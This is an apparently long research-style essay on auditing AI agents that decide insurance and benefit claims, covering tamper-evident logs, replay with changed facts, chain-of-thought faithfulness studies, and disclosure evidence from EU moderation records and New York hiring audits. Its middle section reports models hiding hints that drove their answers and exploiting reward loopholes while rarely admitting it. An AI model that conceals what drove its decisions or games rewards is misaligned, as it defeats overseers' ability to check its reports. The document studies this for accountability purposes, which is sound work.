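*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a different control, which checks each tool call before it takes effect. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained entry in every case. Nian and colleagues report that over 1,000 calls, the check added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A model usually takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so a user would be unlikely to notice the delay.

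Checking probably takes up most of the 8.3 milliseconds. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for hash-chained logging alone, measured on another system. These are small tests on prototypes, but delays this short are a poor reason not to log.

Even a fast log is not independent if the insurer runs the tool, because an outsider still has only the insurer's account. A test in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) also confirmed that a signed and chained agent log, checked on its own, shows when entries have been changed but not when entries have been deleted from its end.

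*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an auditor can estimate which agent wrote which part of a shared text, even without logs. In the experiments, groups of four to six agents wrote a text together, and each agent slightly biased its choice of words according to its own secret key. An auditor who holds the keys can use these biases to identify the likely writer of each part, and the method assigned 82 to 87% of the text correctly.

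The method was much less successful at identifying which agent caused a failure. When the researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks, software using the method picked the responsible agent in 21.5 to 24.5% of cases, compared with at most 4.2% without it. With the names intact, the software was right in 33 to 54% of cases. Because the answers were wrong about three-quarters of the time when names were removed, they may suggest where a reviewer should look, but they cannot establish who was responsible.

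The operator also has to install the keys before the run, and heavy rewriting of the text weakens the signal. The method can recover only authorship. If several agents produced a storm refusal, it might show which of them wrote the sentence about force 8, but it could not recover the nearest station's blank reply.

### From code to claims

The findings about who writes the record should carry over from coding agents to agents that decide on benefits or credit. Any harness has to call its model, so a proxy can log the traffic whether the agent is repairing a program or assessing a claim. A harness that discards rejected tool calls will discard them in either case.

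The other half of the ledger is harder to transfer to the storm agent. Coding agents in a sandbox start processes and change files on one machine, where a single program can monitor everything. The storm agent acts through a weather service, a claims database and a mail gateway, so its second writer would need to collect evidence from all three. Systems in which several agents share the work, such as Allianz's for spoiled food, would need still more. *HANSARD* proposes further witnesses for messages between agents, writes to an agent's memory, and task handoffs.

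The examiners' success at naming faults is weak evidence that reviewers could do the same for benefit or credit decisions, because every coding task had a known fault and a test that showed whether the agent had fixed it. There is no such test for whether a station 19 kilometres away is close enough, and two competent claims handlers could disagree. The ledger could prove that the model received the reading of 55 and treated it as the wind speed at the house, but a person would still have to decide whether the policy allowed that.

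The study's participants read about software faults, so it also did not measure whether readers overrate the evidence in a file about a person. They might overrate it more, because a claims file contains fewer hard results, like a failed test, that could contradict a plausible explanation. But a benefits officer who knows the rules and the usual excuses might be more sceptical than the participants were.

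The coding tasks contained no real personal data either. In the storm run, the first model call would copy the homeowner's name, address and claim form into the ledger, which nobody is supposed to edit. In Dai and colleagues' design, each link of the chain depends only on a hash of the text, so an operator with the right to delete could remove her details without breaking the chain. Nobody could then compare that part of the ledger with the harness's record.

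## Do stated reasons match what drove the decision?

Even a ledger outside the harness cannot prove that comparing 55 with 62 led to the storm refusal. The model might have refused because of an instruction about costs and written down the comparison anyway.

Courts have the same problem with people. When the Supreme Court allowed officials to testify about their reasons in *Overton Park*, it assumed that officials know them. Psychologists have been testing that assumption for nearly fifty years, and it is fairer to judge an agent against their results than against an ideal official who always knows their own reasons.

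### People explaining their own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a fake consumer survey in which 52 passers-by picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

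In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later did a word-association task. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the word pairs, but they almost never cited them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

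Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a choice. Their best evidence comes from 152 students who read a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased that impact. Students who had not read the description predicted almost exactly the same effect, so the readers' reports about their own feelings were no better than an outsider's guess.

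These studies don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected mistakes. They also concede that a cue can be necessary for a choice without being its main cause, and that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tested whether people know the causes of a decision, whereas introspection is about the process of deciding. This may be a good defence of introspection, but a reviewer wants to know the causes.

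A person who praised the fabric in the stocking study might have been partly right, but *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which the explanation had to be wrong. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers also counted every later sign of detection.

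Some participants justified their choice by citing features found only on the face they had rejected. Raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. A reviewer who believes a witness because the account is detailed and confident is relying on signs that did not distinguish true explanations from false ones in this study.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They gave 160 people a questionnaire and secretly reversed two of the statements before discussing their answers with them. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor email on a large scale might then see their agreement next to the opposite statement. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

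Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, doubt that people are this blind to their choices. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which then showed each of them the wrong picture eight times. They mentioned 56% of the swaps. After learning about the trick, they identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned. Their pupils had also widened at unmentioned swaps. In a second experiment, which used faces as the 2005 study had, 23 people identified only 29% of the unmentioned swaps, so the criticism is much stronger for the first experiment's photographs.

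The criticism doesn't make the explanations any more reliable, because an official who knowingly goes along with the wrong file misleads a reviewer as much as one who doesn't notice. Ten people in the photograph experiment never mentioned a swap, and eight of them said they had given reasons for pictures they had not chosen. Most of the ten thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

### Before and after taking a position

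The timing of an explanation also matters. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including capital punishment. Some answered anonymously, while others expected to justify their views to another participant in a recorded conversation. Half of all participants wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and half afterwards. Coders scored each text from 1 to 7 for how many sides of the issue it considered and how well it connected them.

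| | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Accountable to someone whose views they did not know | 2.05 | 1.39 |

Expecting to be questioned made people more thoughtful if they had not yet committed to a position, and more one-sided if they had. All four scores are low, so these are differences of degree. Participants who knew their questioner's politics and had not yet taken a position simply moved their stated views towards the questioner's.

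In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, a review of earlier research, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability improves judgement most when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares how they reached the decision and whose views they do not know. Tetlock said in an interview with Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

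According to INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest – Sometimes* (2000), professional auditors and salespeople both distorted new information in favour of whichever option was ahead. Accountability reduced this slightly among the salespeople but not among the auditors. *Do the Right Thing* found that accountability could lead advertising staff in a simulated meeting to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, at the expense of accuracy.

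An insurer that asks a claims handler to explain a refusal only after the customer objects is therefore likely to get a one-sided defence. Handlers should write down their reasons before they enter the decision. None of these experiments can show whether the same timing would make an AI agent more careful.

### Planting a hint

Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful to the extent that it reflects what determined the output. The most common test of faithfulness resembles the stocking study. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. They then ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether that influence appears in the stated reasoning.

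Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then write reasoning that justified it on other grounds (described in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, 2024). Those models lacked the long reasoning training of later ones, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on models trained to reason at length. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer key left in the file. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models in environments where a loophole gave a high score for a wrong answer. The models learned to use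 the loophole almost every time, but in most of these environments it appeared in their reasoning in under 2% of cases. Labs have since replaced both models, so the percentages may not hold for a current agent.

A high rate of admissions isn't enough to make explanations trustworthy, because a model could mention every fact in the file whether or not it mattered. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) therefore requires an explanation to mention an inserted fact if and only if the fact changed the decision. It builds on a measure of how strongly, across many cases, whether the fact changed the decision correlates with whether the explanation mentions it.

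To see why both halves of the definition are needed, suppose a tester adds "this customer has complained before" to 200 storm claims.

| | Explanation mentions the complaint | Explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | 10 | 30 |
| Decision did not change | 40 | 120 |

In these invented results, the agent mentions the complaint in a quarter of the cases where the complaint changed the decision and in a quarter of those where it did not. The correlation is zero, so a reader cannot tell from a mention whether the complaint mattered, even though the agent "admitted" its influence ten times.

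The hint test's weakness is that few real files contain a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions. One sign is a model that gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues differently each time. An agent would show this pattern if it called a station 19 kilometres away close enough when the reading favoured the insurer, but too far away when the reading favoured the customer. In that study, models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

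### Editing the reasoning

Another test is to alter a model's reasoning and see whether its answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues cut off Claude models' reasoning early, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and then let the models finish, in a 2023 study. If the answer stays the same when half the reasoning is missing, the missing half probably did not determine it. The models still reached the correct answer in many of these trials, though how often varied by task and model.

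For the storm refusal, a tester could replace the comparison of 55 and 62 in the model's reasoning with a sentence stating that the station is too far away to show the wind at the house. If the model still refused, the comparison probably did not drive the refusal. But the model might also have recognized the new sentence as out of place and ignored it, in which case the result would show little about the original reasoning. The test requires access to the raw reasoning, so the insurer usually cannot run it.

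*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* also reports a more general objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that existing tests compare a model's outputs with each other and do not examine its internal workings. The objection is correct, but it matters more to a scientist than to someone disputing a refusal. If changing an input reliably changes the result, the reviewer has learned what they needed to know without understanding the mechanism.

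### When a task needs the written reasoning

In 2025 the evaluation group METR partly defended chains of thought in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. METR pointed out that a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, so it is unsurprising when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. They repeated the test with hints that the model could use only by working through several steps. The reasoning then almost always showed that the model had used the hint. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion that year. They distinguished reasoning text that a model needs to compute an answer from text that only rationalises an answer it could have given anyway.

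If a claim involves twelve dates and two overlapping policies, a model will probably need to work through them in writing, and an auditor can learn a lot from the text. But in the storm refusal, a model can compare 55 with 62 without writing anything down. A customer's foreign-sounding name or an instruction to save money can also affect a result without any written steps. Reviewers most want to find influences like these, but the argument for trusting the text is weakest for them.

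*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether reading a model's explanation of one decision helps a second model predict what the first will do in a similar case. Explanations from every model tested helped, raising prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The result was the same when the second model read chains of thought instead of explanations written for users. Bigger models did not consistently explain themselves better once they were past a modest level of ability.

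This result is compatible with the failures on hints, because an explanation can correctly describe how an agent treats distant weather stations and still omit that a line in the prompt changed the decision. Such an explanation would help an auditor who wants to know how the agent will handle next month's claims, but the homeowner needs to know what happened with her own claim. Even for the best models, the same method left about two thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected.

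### Agents explaining their moves

Most of these tests use single questions. *TriEx* (2026) instead studied agents playing a card game with betting over several rounds. At each move, the agent stated its beliefs and reasons, and the researchers compared these with its move and with figures calculated from the game, such as its chance of winning. They classed an explanation as rationalised if it contradicted the move, gave an implausible justification or left out a belief that mattered.

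Most explanations were faithful before the shared cards appeared. Rationalised explanations became much more common in later rounds, as the agents had more information to handle. The criteria don't fully separate rationalisation from honest error, since an agent that honestly miscalculates its chances might also give an implausible justification. But either fault would mislead a reviewer, and a run in which a query fails and the agent uses a substitute reading is more like a late round than an early one.

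*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt a model's explanations of its own decisions. Models lack access to the internal processes that produce their output. Asking for an explanation can itself change the decision. Models may also give coherent but misleading reasons, for example to please the user. The lack of access matters most when someone questions an agent after a run. Even in the same session, the model must infer its motives mainly from the transcript, much as the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's study guessed the effect of a passage. An auditor should therefore give the model's answer about as much weight as another reader's interpretation of the log.

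Asking an agent to explain a decision can change the decision, but this is less of a problem if the harness requests an explanation every time. An insurer could require the agent to write any ground for refusing a claim in a visible field before it can enter a result. The request would then be part of the procedure for every claim, and a replay could include it.

### What to keep when the reasoning is hidden

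The insurer may receive only a summary of the chain of thought and the encrypted copy, which it cannot read. In 2025 Anthropic told developers that a different model from the one doing the work wrote these summaries. If a summary doesn't mention the distance to the weather station, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent ignored it or the summariser left it out.

*Lie to Me* cites research suggesting that a model's internal reasoning can be more faithful than its visible output, so a provider that withholds the reasoning may be withholding the better evidence. The paper also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a reader can tell from the text what influenced the model. Reasoning can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors. A summary can make this worse by omitting more of them, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

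The insurer should still store the summary, labelled as a summary, and the encrypted copy, in case a court can get the provider to decrypt it. If the provider reports the number of reasoning tokens, the insurer should store that too, because a count of zero would mean that no separate chain of thought preceded the answer.

The records the insurer can already read and keep are more valuable than any of these: the complete input to each model call, every tool request and reply, the visible output, and the exact model version and its settings. They let a reviewer test an explanation of the refusal, though they don't provide one. Hashes of the inputs would not be enough, because the reviewer needs the original inputs to rerun the model.

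### Running the claim again with one fact changed

A replay runs a decision again from its stored inputs. If the reviewer changes one fact and repeats the run, the result is evidence about that fact's influence, regardless of the reasons the agent gave. For the storm refusal, the reviewer would begin with the last model call before the decision, whose input contains the instructions, the clause, the claim form and both weather replies. The reviewer would first disconnect the database and the mail gateway so that the test cannot send a letter.

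The reviewer has to run each version many times and compare how often each outcome occurs, because models usually choose their words partly at random. The same input can produce a refusal on one run and a payment on the next. Setting the randomness to zero doesn't always solve this, because providers process many customers' requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change the output.

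Suppose the insurer's instructions had also contained the line "avoid unnecessary payouts". The following results are invented.

| Version of the file | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92 |
| Wind reading of 70 km/h instead of 55 | 4 |
| Second station 150 km away instead of 19 | 90 |
| Different customer name | 91 |
| Line about payouts removed | 40 |

If the reviewer takes these counts as the true rates, they can calculate how many of the 92 refusals depended on each fact. With a reading of 70, the agent refuses in only 4 runs. Even if all 4 would also have ended in refusal at 55, at least 88 of the 92 refusals (96%) must have depended on the lower reading. The letter's claim that the wind speed mattered was therefore correct.

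The same calculation for the line about payouts, which the letter didn't mention, gives at least 52 out of 92, or 57%. Both results can be true, because a refusal may have needed both the low reading and the line about payouts.

The station's distance had little effect. With the station 150 kilometres away, the agent did not refuse in 10 of 100 runs, so at most 10 of the 92 original refusals depended on the station being nearer. This replay could expose a post hoc rationalisation, such as the insurer later explaining that its agent relies only on stations within 25 kilometres. An agent following that rule would not refuse on a reading from 150 kilometres away.

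The result for the customer's name is less conclusive. With 100 runs of each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points, so the test could miss a bias that denied payment to one customer in twenty. With 1,000 runs of each, the margin falls to about 2.5 points. An auditor could also spread the runs over many claims to check whether any bias extends beyond this one.

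In 8 of 100 runs on the unchanged file, the agent did not refuse the claim. Ping values reproducible decisions partly as a safeguard against capricious ones, and a homeowner could fairly object that her refusal depended in part on chance, which no explanation of a single run would reveal.

#### What a replay can miss

Changing one fact may not change the decision if another fact is enough to produce it. If the homeowner's policy had also expired, the agent might refuse the claim even with a wind reading of 70 kilometres an hour, and a careless reviewer would conclude that the wind reading never mattered. Changing two facts together can reveal such cases, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The reviewer also has to suspect that a fact mattered before testing it.

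The edited file must also be consistent. If the input includes the model's earlier remark that the wind reached only 55, a new reading of 70 will contradict it. The reviewer has to remove such remarks or start from an earlier step. If the reviewer starts earlier, the agent may act differently and query a third station, for which the log has no reply. A fresh query could return data that the weather service has corrected since the original run.

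Time is the biggest practical limit on replays. Providers withdraw old models, sometimes within a year or two of release, while the homeowner has more than three years to sue. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but that doesn't mean an auditor will be able to run them. An insurer that uses a model with published weights can keep its own copy. Other insurers should run a standard set of replays soon after someone objects, and on a random sample of refusals each month, and keep the results. A replay on a successor model would only show how the successor treats the claim, and it might agree with the old model for different reasons.

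### Does a reason have to be a cause?

A lawyer for the insurer could argue that this testing misunderstands what reasons are for. Under *Chenery* and *Morgan*, a court reviews the ground an agency stated and mostly does not examine the official's actual thinking. If Nisbett and Wilson are even partly right that people often can't identify what caused their own judgments, a system that required officials to report those causes would not work. By the same logic, a reviewer should judge an AI agent's stated ground on its merits, even if that ground played no part in the model's decision.

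The argument has force because a stated ground gives the homeowner something to attack, whatever caused the refusal. It also commits the insurer to treating other claims the same way. If it refused her claim because the wind stayed below 62, it should pay a neighbour whose reading was 64. For someone who only wants the refusal overturned, attacking a weak ground is quicker and cheaper than proving that the stated ground was not the real reason.

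But a commitment like this works only if someone compares the cases. An agent instructed to hold down payouts could cite the wind reading in one refusal, the age of the roof in the next and a late claim form in the third. Each reason might be accurate and sufficient in its own case. The unfairness would lie in how hard the agent looked for a reason to refuse, and a court that reads one letter at a time would never see it. Such a court would also miss an agent that applied the clause strictly to some customers and generously to others based on their names.

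The courts' exception for pretext exists for this kind of case. Regulation B and the GDPR, as the CJEU reads it, go further and require that the stated reason produced the result, not just that it would justify it. The insurer's lawyer is therefore right about whether a refusal can be defended, but wrong to treat its cause as irrelevant.

Replay may also weaken the case for not investigating what caused a decision. Like reading a log, it can be done without questioning officials, and it could supply the strong evidence of bad faith that a challenger needs before a court will look further. The homeowner cannot run the replay herself, because the insurer has the prompt, the stored inputs and the account with the model provider. Someone with the power to order the test would have to do it for her.

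## What organisations record and disclose in practice

Even when a court orders a replay, it can only happen if the insurer kept the inputs. The best evidence on how organisations handle duties to record and disclose comes from the EU's public database of content moderation decisions, a New York City law on hiring software, and a survey of practitioners. These sources cover decisions by platforms, employers and the software they use, not AI agents in particular. But a company that runs an agent would have much the same reasons to keep good or bad records.

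### Twenty-five statements out of 4.7 billion

Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms send each statement of reasons to the affected user and a copy without personal data to a public database. By 16 November 2026 the database listed about 4.7 billion statements. Its form has 35 fields but no field for four of the ten questions Brandes asks of a decision record: why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can repeat the decision, and how to challenge it.

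Platforms could answer these questions in free text, so Brandes checked whether they do. He put the 396 platforms in the database's filter into random order and took the first statement listed for each on 2 November 2026, skipping platforms with none, until he had 25. For two of them, he used later dates because of database errors. The sample ranges from Reddit and Airbnb to national marketplaces. Each platform counts once, however many statements it files, so the sample shows more about what platforms do than about the typical statement.

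Brandes wrote his coding rule before he opened the statements. Text counted as explaining a decision if it named the feature or behaviour that the decision rested on, even in the words of a narrower rule, such as "Photo Quality Issue". After the first 13 statements, but before any grades were assigned, he adopted a stricter reading that accepted only a statement of fact about the particular item. He reports both and treats the original rule as primary.

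| What a reader needs to know | Full answers, original rule | Full answers, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| What someone claimed about the item | 7 | 1 |
| Why the matter was unsettled | 0 | 0 |
| What material the platform considered | 7 | 1 |
| Who decided | 25 | 25 |
| Which rule applied, and how | 7 | 1 |
| What the restriction is, where and for how long | 25 | 25 |
| What the restriction does not establish | 0 | 0 |
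| What must stay true for it to hold | 1 | 0 |
| Whether anyone can repeat the decision | 0 | 0 |
| How to challenge it | 0 | 0 |

Eighteen statements, or 24 under the stricter count, had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. Most of the 18 restated the ground, described the process or named no rule. The only statement that passed both tests was about a browser extension removed for requesting two named permissions it did not use, which its developer could check quickly. At the other extreme, one statement listed five possible reasons and said the content was not in German, but recorded the content's language as German.

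The gap between seven and one comes from how the two rules define a reason. A seller who reads "Photo Quality Issue" can take another photograph, so the original rule suits a user who wants to fix the problem. The stricter rule is better for a user who wants to object, because the seller needs to know what the platform found wrong with the photograph to argue that it is fine.

A language model did the coding, a second model reviewed it, and Brandes checked the grades, so an independent human coder might grade differently. The finding that challenge routes are missing is less open to interpretation. A keyword search on four of the questions, including the one about challenge routes, agreed with the coding in 93 of 95 cases.

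Users may still have learned how to appeal, because the law requires platforms to explain this in the statement they send to the user. The public form has no field for this explanation, so an outsider with access only to the database cannot test whether platforms provide it. Brandes did not examine the statements sent to users, which may also contain fuller reasons.

Larger studies mostly compare the structured fields. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) analysed 156 million statements from two months. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X, and X reported that it used no automation. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) compared 353 million statements from the eight largest social media platforms with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of them at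 X.

These differences are hard to interpret, because TikTok may remove more content than X or may count its decisions differently. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, attribute this to the structure of the database, which gives platforms wide discretion over what they disclose. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) uses language models to match the database's categories with platforms' terms and conditions. This matching could show which clause might cover a removal, but not which one the platform applied.

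### The view from inside

Chappidi and colleagues asked practitioners what their organisations record, why they record it and what changed as a result. They recruited 400 people with software development experience through an online panel and kept 100 who had worked with or managed algorithmic systems. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had five years' experience or less.

Of the 100, 87 said their organisation automatically records information about its system. The most common reasons were internal, with 74 mentioning monitoring or improving the system's performance and 65 mentioning checking that it works or finding faults. Fewer mentioned legal compliance (31) than monitoring staff (47). Only 11 said that anyone outside the organisation had ever queried or challenged its records.

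Respondents described different effects on staff. One wrote that employees "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant". Others described depressed colleagues and an "Orwellian feeling".

The evidence of falsification is thin because only one respondent described bulk changes before an audit. The paper also lists tactics that employees may use, such as delaying or falsifying entries, but it does not count cases. Brandes slightly overstates the evidence when he writes that some respondents described colleagues falsifying records. The survey shows that manipulation can happen but not how often, and people who falsify records have little reason to tell a researcher.

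### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results by sex and race every year. The employer must also publish a summary and notify candidates. The main published figure is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

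In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

Nobody can say how many of the others broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. If two employers use identical software but only one gives the software's score more weight than any other factor, only that employer needs an audit. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or had nothing to report. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", and in Zhao's terms, the claim that an employer complied is usually undecidable.

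Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer had already taken down a report that showed two ratios below 0.8.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier figure, which counted single ratios, because each audit contains many. Some audits contained almost no information about real hiring, and in at least one, the auditor had invented applicants' scores with a random-number function. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not establish which jobs the tool was used for. Some employers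 posted each year's report at the same web address, so the old report disappeared unless somebody had archived it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department that enforces the law had reviewed the postings of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, as *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports. The department had received two complaints in two years, and when the auditors made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, staff routed three correctly.

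Relying on complaints was unlikely to work. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants are often unaware that an AI tool has screened them. When an employer breaks the duty to notify, the applicants most likely to complain may therefore not know they have a reason to.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive agency with a new commissioner, more staff and a focus that includes algorithmic decisions. The counts of posted audits all predate these changes. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), city agencies also self-report which AI tools they use, and some risk assessments are voluntary.

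### Does paperwork replace scrutiny?

Two older theories predict much of this. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's control systems instead of its work. Organisations then put their effort into being easy to audit, and a clean report can reassure people even though nobody has looked at what happened. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, found that American employers responded to vague discrimination laws by creating visible structures such as written policies and complaint offices. Judges gradually came to accept these structures as evidence of compliance without asking whether they worked.

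The content moderation database fits Power's account well. One platform explained in a statement that its staff did not know the date of the content, so they entered the date of the decision in order to upload the form. The software accepted the entry, but it was useless as a record of the content's date.

New York fits this pattern less well. If employers responded to vague laws with easy symbolic gestures, far more of them should have posted a bias audit. The likely reason they didn't is that an audit, unlike a written policy, can produce evidence against them. An impact ratio of 0.6, for example, gives a rejected applicant's lawyer a place to start. Wright and colleagues calculate that the city's fines could reach 547,500 dollars a year at most, while a discrimination suit could cost much more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fines. Many employers may have had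 no tool that the law covered, but the auditors' accounts suggest that some withheld their results deliberately.

Edelman's point about authorities has better support, since the city found one problem in documents where the state found at least 17. But poor training would produce the same gap as too much trust in paperwork. These studies also do not test how courts would treat a posted audit.

Most survey respondents said their organisations used records to run and repair their systems, which suggests that the records are not kept mainly for appearances and gives engineers a reason to want accurate entries. The records may not help anyone else, though. An engineer looking for a fault may never need to know why a reading from 19 kilometres away was good enough, and in most of these organisations no outsider had ever asked such a question.

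The storm insurer would probably willingly publish a policy on the responsible use of agents. It would be less willing to publish the distance to the weather station for every refused claim, because that figure could cause it to lose a dispute. Regulators should therefore focus on requiring insurers to disclose the distance.

### What a bad record can still do

A disclosure law can change behaviour even if the disclosures are poor. Some New York employers stopped using automated hiring tools altogether although nobody was enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. The law deterred these employers from using the tools, but not necessarily from discriminating, because a human recruiter who takes over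 the screening may be just as biased and does not have to be audited.

Poor records can also expose misconduct. Researchers learned about the invented scores because the law required the report to be posted on a public website, and they know about the two low ratios in the withdrawn report because others had archived it. The state auditors had no better documents than the city but read them more carefully. Researchers found the inconsistencies at X by comparing two accounts the company itself had given.

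In each case, someone independent had time to read the record and often had a second document to compare it with. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive and a ban on overwriting old reports. Both are cheap and would help even if the audits got no better, though not with audits that employers never publish.

### Patterns that no single file contains

In the example where 50 men and 40 women advanced, each of the 60 rejected women could have a plausible reason for rejection on file. A reviewer would see the disparity only by comparing the two groups. At the men's rate, ten more women would have advanced, but the comparison cannot identify which ten.

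Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. New York lets auditors combine data from several jobs and employers, which can hide a disparity completely. These figures are invented:

| Job | Men advanced | Women advanced | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Clerk | 30 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 75 of 200 | 0.94 |

A Stanford study found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role (reported in Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). For example, a tool can disadvantage women applying to be drivers and men applying to be clerks, yet look fair when the results are combined.

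Missing data create a similar problem. Suppose that 20 more people applied in this section's first impact ratio example, and that nobody knows their sex or how the tool treated them. Following Gerchick and colleagues' method, assume that all 20 were women. The women's rate would be 40 out of 120 if the tool rejected them all and 60 out of 120 if it advanced them all, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1. Of the published audits, 83% lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and on this calculation 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, and the share falls to 28% if the unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the known ones.

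An auditor also needs records of favourable decisions. The EU's moderation database holds billions of statements about restrictions, but it omits the posts that platforms left up and excludes personal data, so nobody can use it alone to find out whether a platform removes one group's posts more often than another's. To test whether the storm agent treats customers with foreign-sounding names worse, an auditor would need the claims it paid as well as those it refused, along with the customers' names, which the insurer might have deleted from its logs for good privacy reasons.

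A disparity does not prove that a decision was unlawful. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, explains in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the test under American civil rights law is whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. She warns that the Trump administration is attacking this part of the law, which would make the statistics less useful to applicants. To apply the test, a reviewer has to go from the table to the individual files and see what the tool read about each applicant and how it used that information. An employer that kept only the totals could show a disparity, but not whether it had a good reason for it.

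## Court cases about public decisions made with AI

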